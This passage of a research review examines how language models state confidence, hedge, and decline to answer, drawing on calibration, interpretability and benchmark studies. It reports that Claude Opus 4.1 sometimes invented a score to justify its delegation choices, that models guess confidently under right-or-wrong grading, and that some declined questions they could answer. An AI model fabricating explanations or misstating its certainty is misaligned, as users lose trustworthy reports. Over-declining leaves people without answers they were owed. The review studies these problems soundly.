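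Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with this kind of rule in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. A model answered a two-option question, received advice from another model, was told how accurate that adviser was, and then answered again. The researchers could show the model its first answer or hide it, which is impossible with people because they remember what they said. Models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their first answer, relative to advice that agreed with it. They were also more confident in their first answer, and less willing to change it, when they could see it.

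Much of this work inferred confidence from the models' probabilities, so it doesn't directly measure what they would have stated. But both effects are a problem for anyone who asks "Are you sure?" in the middle of a conversation. The model's reply will depend partly on its having already given an answer and partly on the doubt in the question, and neither is evidence about whether the answer is correct. A user who wants an independent opinion does better to ask the question neutrally in a new conversation.

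### Whether "probably" means probably

People also disagree about what hedges mean. In 1964 Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, proposed that intelligence reports use "probable" for a chance of about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" for about 93%. His colleagues never fully adopted the scheme. Even so, people's average interpretations of such words are fairly consistent.

Language models interpret expressions of uncertainty much as people do. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) had models read statements in which someone expressed uncertainty and estimate how likely that person thought the statement was to be true. Seven of the ten models gave estimates similar to people's. However, whether the statement was actually true influenced the models more than it influenced people.

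Models have more difficulty using uncertainty words for their own answers. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compared how decisively a model worded an answer with how consistently it gave that answer when sampled again. By default, models answered decisively even when their samples contradicted one another. When told to hedge if unsure, they hedged more, but the hedges matched the inconsistent answers poorly. Similarly, Ji and colleagues found that how uncertain a model sounds is only moderately related to how much its answers vary.

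Confident wording was no better a guide to correctness. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked models to express their confidence in words, and on average 47% of the confidently worded answers were wrong. These results come from models that are now at least two years old. Models' numerical confidence has become much more accurate since then, so their hedges have probably improved too, but a model that gives accurate numbers on request may still leave out "probably" when nobody asks how confident it is.

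Readers respond to hedges. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the model's ordinary explanations, people overestimated its accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

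The researchers then changed the explanations to express low, medium or high confidence according to the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So readers can use hedges that reflect the model's internal confidence. But in this experiment the researchers matched the wording to that confidence, and in ordinary use a model has to do that itself.

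The grammatical form of a hedge also affects how people respond to it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. As Austin would have expected, people seem to take the first-person form to mean that a speaker is declining to vouch for the answer, whether or not the system is capable of vouching for anything.

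### When the number is worth having

The studies used different questions and models, and asked for a confidence rating at different points. Here are their AUROCs for confidence stated as a number.

| Questions | Model | When it gave the number | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | With the answer | 0.94–0.96 | Meyer and colleagues |
| Claims in biographies | DeepSeek Flash | With each claim | 0.88 | Meyer and colleagues |
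| Questions about tables | A Gemini model | With the answer | 0.81 | *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* |
| Trivia | Gemma 3 27B | After the answer | 0.71 | Kumaran and colleagues |
| Trivia | Gemma 3 4B | With the answer | 0.55 | *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* |
| Naming a word from its definition | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | Before the answer | 0.50–0.59 | Xia, Zhang and colleagues |

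How well stated confidence tracks correctness depends heavily on the model. On trivia alone, it ranges from barely above chance to nearly perfect, although the models differ in training and age as well as size. A confidence number from a small open model is usually not worth reading unless someone has tested that model on similar questions.

Stated confidence tracks correctness best when a test mixes things the model knows with things it doesn't, as trivia does. It tracks correctness much less well when all the questions are very hard, and o3's ratings on such questions were hardly better than random. Users are also least able to judge the answers to these questions themselves.

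Timing probably matters, since the lowest figures come from ratings that models gave before answering. But those models were also older and the task was unusual, so the table can't separate these effects. A user loses nothing by asking for the number along with the answer, in the same neutral words each time, and using it to decide which answers to check first. That only requires answers with higher numbers to be more likely to be correct. Taking "90%" at face value also requires calibration, which varied much more from test to test, even for the same model.

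## Saying "I don't know": what triggers it and when it is apt

A model that gives a confidence number also gives an answer, which the user can check or ignore. Saying "I don't know" withholds the answer, which protects the user from a mistake if the model would have been wrong but deprives them of something useful if it would have been right. Whether a model should decline therefore depends on how likely its answer is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do, though something else may actually make it decline.

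### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one cause of declining to answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using *features*, units that mostly respond to something recognisable, such as a sport or Texas. For a given prompt, they followed the connections between active features, then checked the result by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

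One prompt used the name Michael Batkin, which the model did not recognise. When the researchers gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a chat, it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

A group of "can't answer" features led to the apology. Features that respond to chats in general activate this group, so it is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-person and known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. Weakening the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes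 produced replies such as "Underspecified".

In a chat, this model tends to decline to answer unless it recognises something that switches this tendency off. A refusal therefore suggests that the model didn't recognise the subject, which is some evidence that it doesn't know the answer. But it may also recognise a subject and respond without knowing the answer.

The model made the second kind of mistake when asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. It had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

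This mechanism is only part of the explanation. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not stop the model from naming Jordan's sport, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers also say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give better evidence that the mechanism is general. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. At the last token of the name, some directions in the activations responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four categories. The direction for unknown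 names responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song.

The researchers found these directions in the base models, before any training to decline. When they steered the chat version of the smaller model with the direction for unknown names, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about such names. Removing the direction from the weights made the model decline much less often than usual. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response. The signal also affects recall. Strengthening it made the parts of the network that fetch facts about a name attend less to the name.

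### What the refusal is a sign of

In these models, "I don't know" is largely a sign that the model does not recognise the name in the question. This is informative, because a model has usually learned fewer facts about names it doesn't recognise. But name recognition alone can't determine which questions about a person the model should decline, because the name is equally familiar in all of them. For example, a model that recognises Karpathy's name may have learned where he has worked but not the title of his third paper.

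An older chat model from the first generation of Gemma, also with about 2 billion parameters, had a more specific warning sign. Ferrando and colleagues took questions the model had tried to answer and looked for directions whose activity, before the answer began, differed between right and wrong answers. The best one predicted which answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.73. It also responded to ordinary sentences about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The model had answered all these questions, so this signal of likely error didn't make it decline.

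Recognising a name had much less effect on what the smaller Gemma 2 model said about its knowledge than on whether it declined to answer. When asked whether it was sure it knew a certain player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know. Steering with the same directions changed this only slightly.

The wording of a refusal can also misdescribe its cause. Haiku's reply about Batkin suggests that it had looked through records, but it had not searched anything. "I don't recognise that name" would have better described the state that helped cause the reply.

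### Four phases of one experiment

Kumaran and colleagues used a wider range of questions to study whether models decline to answer when their confidence is low. Their study had four phases, all using the same 1,000 questions except the third, which used half of them.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options. One question asked who had won a certain engineering award in 2010, and the wrong options ranged from a plausible name to "Golden Gate". The researchers measured confidence in two ways. One was the probability of the chosen option, corrected with a temperature that they had fitted on 1,000 other questions. The other was a verbal rating of the answer in a separate exchange. Since the models could not yet decline, a decision to decline could not have influenced either measure. For GPT-4o, the corrected probability had an AUROC of 0.75 on the test questions and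 the verbal rating only 0.55. (The main text gives 0.90 for the probability, apparently on the questions used to fit the temperature.)

In the second phase, the models could decline by choosing a fifth option. The prompt included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Share declined when it could | Accuracy of the answers it then gave | Estimated accuracy on declined questions |
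|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 59% |

The last two columns follow from the paper's counts of right, wrong and declined questions. For Gemma and Qwen, the paper reports slightly higher accuracies on the answered questions, which don't match its counts. The estimates assume that each model could have given as many right answers in the second phase as in the first.

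Declining was only weak evidence that a model didn't have the answer. GPT-4o declined 566 questions and would have got about 337 of them right. It declined about 53% (337/637) of the questions it would have got right and 63% (229/363) of those it would have got wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 0.84, so declining should lower the odds that GPT-4o would have been right by only about a sixth.

Whether so much caution was apt depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *k* points and declining scores zero. GPT-4o would have scored 637 − 363*k* when it had to answer and 300 − 134*k* when it could decline, so the option to decline raises its score only if *k* is more than about 1.5. Its caution would be worthwhile for a question about a drug dose, where a mistake may be very harmful, but not for a pub quiz that takes off one point for each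 error.

The researchers then fitted a rule that predicts GPT-4o's decision from its first-phase confidence *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.75 − 4.87c))

By this rule, GPT-4o declines to answer 58% of the time at a confidence of 0.5 and 16% of the time at 0.9. Question difficulty, question content and the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia all predicted its decisions much less well than confidence did. In a statistical model that included all of these factors, a typical change in confidence had about ten times as much effect as a typical change in any other factor.

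Confidence was therefore the best predictor tested, but knowing GPT-4o's confidence removes only about 11% of the uncertainty about whether it will decline. The confidence level at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or decline is also unclear. The paper puts it at about 77%, while the rule above implies 56%.

### Steering the decision

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence to test whether confidence affects how often the model declines to answer. Of 500 questions, it declined 28% without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability between the fifth option and the real answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

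This is weaker evidence about confidence than it looks. The researchers computed the steering direction from runs in which the model could decline. They compared questions where it strongly preferred answering over declining with questions where it barely preferred answering, so the direction may partly represent the choice to decline. Their estimate of 67% has a similar problem. The model declines by choosing the fifth option, so shifting probability away from that option is nearly the same as declining less. Computing the direction from the first phase, when the model had no fifth option, would have been a fairer test.

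Steering had a much larger effect on how often the model answered than on how accurate its answers were. The model got 59% of its answers right when it answered a third of the questions, and 54% when it answered 93% of them.

### Instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models when to decline. A model had to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be right, and decline if the estimate was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. For GPT-4o, the fitted threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was

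T = 1.80c − 97.6

where both T and the first-phase confidence *c* are percentages. If GPT-4o had followed the instruction exactly, and if *c* were the confidence it consulted, T would equal *c*. But at a confidence of 80%, T is only 46%. At that confidence, GPT-4o usually declined when told to answer only if it was more than 50% sure.

The other models were also too cautious at 80% confidence, with switching points of about 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek came closest to following the instruction on average, but its behavior changed only gradually as the threshold rose. Its fitted rule predicts that, at 80% confidence, it would still answer about a third of the time when told to answer only if it was 100% sure.

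The threshold and the confidence affected GPT-4o's decisions by similar amounts. But a stricter instruction would do little for users of such a model, since raising the threshold by ten points raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers by only about one percentage point.

The prompt that worked for the other models had little effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline every question at the 100% threshold. Thirteen of the 20 made it decline more than 80% of the questions at that threshold, so the original wording was probably an unlucky choice. Still, two prompts with the same meaning produced very different behaviour, which is some evidence against the view that the decision rests on a stable belief.

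The study also tested a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions in the second phase. This is reasonable, since about 40 refusals are too few to model well. But the finding that confidence guided declining "in every case" therefore covers only models that decline fairly often. A model that almost always answers may have the same confidence signal and not use it, or may not have it.

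### The part played by verbal confidence

The two measures of confidence were moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43), and each improved predictions of whether a model would decline to answer, even when the other was already included. For GPT-4o in the second phase, the question's difficulty and content accounted for 4% of the uncertainty about whether it would decline. Adding either measure of confidence raised this to 15%, and adding both raised it to about 22%. Verbal confidence also independently improved predictions for the other three models and in the fourth phase, though only very slightly for DeepSeek in that phase.

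This is surprising because, in all four models, verbal confidence was worse than the corrected probabilities at predicting whether answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the probabilities. A model's decision to decline therefore depends partly on the same evaluation as its confidence rating, even when that evaluation is poor. Improving the evaluation might make both the ratings and the refusals more useful.

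Something besides confidence also affects the decision to decline. After the researchers controlled for both measures of confidence, Gemma's activations just before it answered in the first phase still predicted which questions it would later decline (AUROC 0.77). The researchers don't know what this signal is, but it does not seem to be hidden knowledge of whether the answer was right, because the part of the activations that predicted correctness added nothing (AUROC 0.51).

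### Delegating to a teammate

A prompt that invites a model to decline may lead it to imitate a cautious assistant. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tried to avoid this by adapting tests from research on animals, which cannot say how sure they are but can skip a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model sees 50 earlier questions with its own answers and is told which ones a teammate got right. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the team to get as many right as possible.

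A model that can use its own confidence should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman measured how well each model's decisions to answer or pass correlated with whether it had been right on the same questions in an earlier test, controlling for topic, question length and other visible signs of difficulty. Many of the models showed some of this ability, and newer ones usually did better, but the highest correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. For models whose token probabilities were available, the decisions correlated more strongly with how spread out those probabilities had been, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model.

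The models also relied on misleading signs of difficulty. Several delegated more often when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than either member would have done alone. It did so on two of the four sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

Some models seemed to generally prefer answering, and others delegating. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on these experiments, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too rarely. The models' explanations were also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.1 had never been told its score on the earlier questions, but when it explained its choices, it sometimes invented one, which changed to suit its decision.

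Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were of getting each question right. In most cases, their decisions in the game were more closely related to their token probabilities than their stated confidence was, and less closely related to visible signs of difficulty. A model's decisions can therefore be a better indicator of its uncertainty than its stated confidence.

In a second test, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question had been wrong, without showing them the answer, and asked them to choose a different one. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have said. Many models changed their answers more often after this prompt than after one saying only that the earlier answer had been lost, but even the best showed only about half the increase that perfect self-prediction would produce. Only three models, all from OpenAI, had results on both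 question sets that Ackerman could not explain by simpler strategies, such as choosing at random. The models that did well on this test were not the same as those that did well at delegating, so predicting one's own answer and judging whether it is right may be separate abilities.

### How often leading models decline

The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest. More recent figures come from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, created at the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software, and models may decline to answer. The company publishes three scores, which Artificial Analysis (2025) defines in terms of the numbers of right (R), wrong (W) and declined (D) questions:

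accuracy = R / (R + W + D)

hallucination rate = W / (W + D)

index = 100 · (R − W) / (R + W + D)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of declining, out of those it did not get right. This differs from the share of its answers that are wrong.

Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6 Astra first on the index with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. These scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Since the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%. The same arithmetic gives approximate figures for other models. Artificial Analysis published the scores of the two Gemini models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

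| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |

The rates could be off by a few points because the published scores are rounded, and the company has revised the test since it first appeared. Even so, most of these models gave wrong answers much more often than they declined to answer. When Claude Fable 5.1 did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer nearly three times in four. But only about 26% of the answers it gave were wrong, because it answered so many questions correctly.

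MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, has the lowest hallucination rate on the company's list, at 1%. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it probably gets this rate by declining nearly everything. An invented example shows how easily that can happen. Three models would each get 500 of 1,000 questions right if they had to answer them all, but they decline in different ways.

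| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index | Likelihood ratio of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines 100 at random | 450 | 450 | 100 | 82% | 0 | 1 |
| Declines 600 at random | 200 | 200 | 600 | 25% | 0 | 1 |
| Declines 300, mostly ones it would get wrong | 450 | 250 | 300 | 45% | 20 | 0.2 |

The second model has the lowest hallucination rate, but its refusals are no more informative than the first model's. Half of its answers are wrong, and it would have correctly answered half of the questions it declined. The third model has a higher hallucination rate, but it is the only one whose refusals distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. Of the 300 questions it declined, it would have got 250 wrong.

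The index does better here, but it also reflects things other than selective declining. It rises when a model knows more, even if the model never declines. A model that would get only 30% of the questions right scores −40 if it answers them all and 0 if it declines them all, so it too can improve its score without distinguishing questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro looks like selective declining, because the share of wrong answers fell by 18 points while the share of right answers fell by only one. Random declining would have removed more right answers than wrong ones, since Gemini 3 Pro gave more right answers. But the newer model may also have known more, which could have hidden some of the right answers lost to declining. Checking this would require making both models answer the questions they declined, as Kumaran and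 colleagues did in their first phase.

### Acting on confidence as a test of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein count an internal state as a belief only if the model uses it to produce its output. The experiments on declining to answer meet a weak version of this requirement. A confidence signal that exists before the model can decline predicts when it will decline. Similar signals predict when it will delegate, which it is unlikely to have practised in training.

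Realists who define belief by its role in behaviour need more than this. If a model acts on a credence, one number for its strength should explain the model's decisions fairly well. Kumaran and colleagues needed two measures of confidence for each model, and even both together left most of the variation in its decisions unexplained. The decisions also changed with the wording of the prompt and often did not fit the threshold the model was given. This looks more like several loosely related signals than a single credence.

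*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state to count as introspective. The description must be accurate, the state must causally influence it, and that influence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also internally represent that it is in that state, rather than simply turn the state into words.

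When a model declines to answer in the fourth phase, it implies that its confidence is below the threshold. For GPT-4o, this was often inaccurate, at least by the researchers' measure of its confidence. Steering Gemma in the third phase gives some evidence of causal dependence. The third condition holds for the models that output only a single digit, because they have no earlier text of their own to read.

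Deflationists' best reply concerns the fourth condition. A model might decline only because no answer has a high score, just as Haiku apologises when no familiar name suppresses its default response. In neither case would the model need to represent its own ignorance. Ackerman tested this explanation with a version of the game in which the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, then saw the question again before answering. The models tested still generally used their uncertainty, but less than in the original game. The independent contribution of verbal confidence also suggests that low answer scores don't fully explain why models decline.

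A deflationist can accept that models have such a signal and still deny that acting on it expresses knowledge or belief. A thermostat switches the heating on when its reading falls below a threshold, without having to know that the room is cold. The realist can answer that a belief guides many kinds of decision, while a thermostat's reading controls one switch. Declining, delegating and rating an answer are different kinds of decision, and all three are related to the model's uncertainty, but only weakly. Nobody has yet shown that one internal state is behind all of them.

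## How training shapes statements about knowledge

When a model rates an answer or declines to give one, it uses phrases it learned in training. Each stage of training rewards something different, and the usual stages don't directly reward a model for accurately stating how sure it is.

### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining favours calibrated token probabilities because, as Nakkiran and colleagues explained, a model that gives an answer too much probability can reduce its penalty by lowering that probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result for all the texts to which a model gives more than some fixed probability. Training should bring the total probability the model gives these texts close to their actual share of the training text.

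The model learns to produce statements about knowledge in the same way. When the training text contains "I don't know", the penalty depends on the probability the model gave those words at that point. The model therefore learns how often people express doubt in a given context, which depends on what the writers knew. The penalty doesn't train the model to write "I don't know" when the model itself lacks the answer.

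Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model with this kind of calibration must make mistakes. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. A method that goes back to Alan Turing gives a good estimate of the share of these facts missing from the training text, which is the share that appear in it exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because it has to continue "Her birthday is" with a date about as often as people do. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these mistakes, but it would predict its training text very badly.

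### Preference training and reinforcement learning

In preference training, people compare two replies, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind they prefer. Raters often can't tell which reply is right, but they can see which one sounds surer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined sets of these comparisons and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, concludes that training on human feedback rewards confident replies regardless of whether they are correct. If raters prefer "It was 1571" to "It was probably 1571" whatever the true date, a model learns to leave out "probably" everywhere, and an answer without "probably" is then no more likely to be right.

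Reinforcement learning on checkable answers typically gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Suppose that on some set of questions a model's favourite answer is right 60% of the time and its second choice is right the other 40%. If it gives its favourite with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives probability q to the one that is right 60% of the time. The pretraining penalty is lowest when q is 0.6, but accuracy is highest when q is 1. Raising q from 0.6 to 1 increases accuracy from 52% to 60%, but the model then gives a probability of 100% to answers that are right 60% of the time. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this pattern. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the model was much less well calibrated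 after reinforcement learning.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared several kinds of training in *Know When You're Wrong*. They started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it further on the same seven tasks. They measured confidence from token probabilities, including the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether an answer was correct.

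| Further training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised examples | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Preference pairs | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues say that reinforcement learning and preference training "degraded" the reliability of confidence. But both methods lowered the ECE, and only preference training lowered the AUROC, by a small amount. The experiment is better evidence that supervised training can repair calibration than that the other methods damage it. The repaired model was trained on the tasks in the test, including the yes-or-no check, so it might do less well on unfamiliar ones.

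The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on when researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one Qwen2.5 model on the same maths problems by different methods and measured how concentrated their token probabilities were. Before any reasoning, this measure predicted whether the model would solve a problem, with an average AUROC of 0.59 for the original model and 0.32 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning. Since 0.5 is chance, 0.32 means that the trained copy tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail.

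After the reasoning, the same copy had the most useful confidence. When Li and colleagues took a vote among only the most confident tenth of its attempts, accuracy rose from 57% to 63%. The same filter lowered the accuracy of the copy trained on worked examples from 60% to 54%. (Two of the four test sets contain only 30 problems each, so these averages are rough.)

Training that rewards only right answers can leave a model's stated confidence uninformative. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but the confidence it stated when asked was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as if it had said "100%" every time. Its stated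 confidence had been barely informative before training too, with an AUROC of 0.54.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model that doesn't know someone's birthday still has about one chance in 365 of guessing it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models keep guessing after post-training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers compete on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to favour models that guess.

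Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 here, but that corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) A model that has a 60% chance of being right would expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should say "I don't know". Under ordinary grading it would expect to score 0.6, so it should answer.

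Kalai and colleagues call a model *behaviourally calibrated* if it responds correctly to every such threshold. Researchers can test this by varying the threshold t and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

The argument is sound as a claim about incentives but less complete as an explanation of how models behave, because benchmarks affect training mostly through developers' choices. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers does create the same incentive directly. Announcing a threshold is not enough to change a model's behaviour, since GPT-4o followed such instructions only loosely. The penalty probably has to be part of the training.

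Adding a constant to the three scores and rescaling them turns the penalty into a credit for abstaining without changing the best strategy. A right answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining during reinforcement learning substantially reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

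With a threshold, a user still learns only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. At t = 0.75, a model answers the same way whether its chance of being right is 76% or 99%, but a stated probability could distinguish the two.

### Teaching confidence by example

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, were the first to show that a model could learn to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They measured the accuracy of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on many types of arithmetic question, then trained it on about 10,000 examples. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's answer, and the confidence it should state, which was set to its accuracy on that type of question. In one example, GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to the nearest hundred, 57,400, but the confidence was only 19% because GPT-3 usually got questions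 of that type wrong.

The training examples covered addition, subtraction and related tasks such as rounding. Lin and colleagues tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
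| Trained stated confidence | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "true", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best signal on the questions with several right answers. GPT-3 got far more of these right than of the training questions, so it needed to be more confident on this unfamiliar material. Its confidence did rise, but not by enough. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did no better than giving every question the same confidence.

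GPT-3 may have partly learned which types of question are difficult, since every question of a type had the same label. Lin and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier given only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The classifier was considerably worse than stated confidence on multiplication and division, but almost as good on questions with several right answers (0.297 against 0.290, in a separate comparison). They also found that 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training. Fifty examples can't cover many types of question, so GPT-3 probably already had some of the information it needed.

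Lin and colleagues also trained GPT-3 to express confidence on a five-step scale of words. The arbitrary names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked slightly better than labels running from "lowest" to "highest". People don't use "john" to express doubt, so GPT-3 must have learned the link between the names and the chance of being right from this training rather than from human writing.

### A failed attempt and its rescue

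*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* gave each question its own label, the confidence the model should learn to state. The study used Gemma 3 4B, which had stated the highest possible confidence for nearly all its answers. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers determined the label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The study was preregistered, including its rules for when to stop.

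The study counted samples that matched the answer key, although it describes this as distilling the agreement among the samples. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would get a target of 5%, even though its samples agreed perfectly. The targets therefore measured how often the model was correct, like the labels that Kadavath and colleagues used for P(IK). For the same reason, a user could not achieve the AUROC of 0.999 that the study reports for ten samples by comparing the answers with one another.

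The plan kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so that the model would not practise wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with very high confidence targets, which taught the model that "95%" was almost always the right confidence to state. After training, the AUROC of stated confidence had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57% to 50%, and the study's rules required stopping.

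In an unplanned second attempt, the training used all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. On 1,000 new questions, the model gave 95% confidence 498 times and was right in 77% of those cases. It gave 5% confidence 494 times and was right in 22%. The likelihood ratios are about 3.4 and 0.29. Both confidence levels were too extreme, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better than the entropy of the model's token probabilities did (AUROC 0.701). Accuracy again fell to 50%, so the training had changed the answers as well as the confidence.

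For comparison, another copy of the model was trained on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled among them. Its training data contained "5%" and "95%" as often as the properly trained model's did, and it learned its training examples equally well, but on new questions its AUROC was 0.501. The improvement therefore came from the pairing of numbers with answers, not from practice in writing numbers. The properly trained model also improved on MMLU, which was not in its training, but only from 0.535 to 0.616. These results come from one small model and one training run, so they need repeating.

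### Rewarding the true probability

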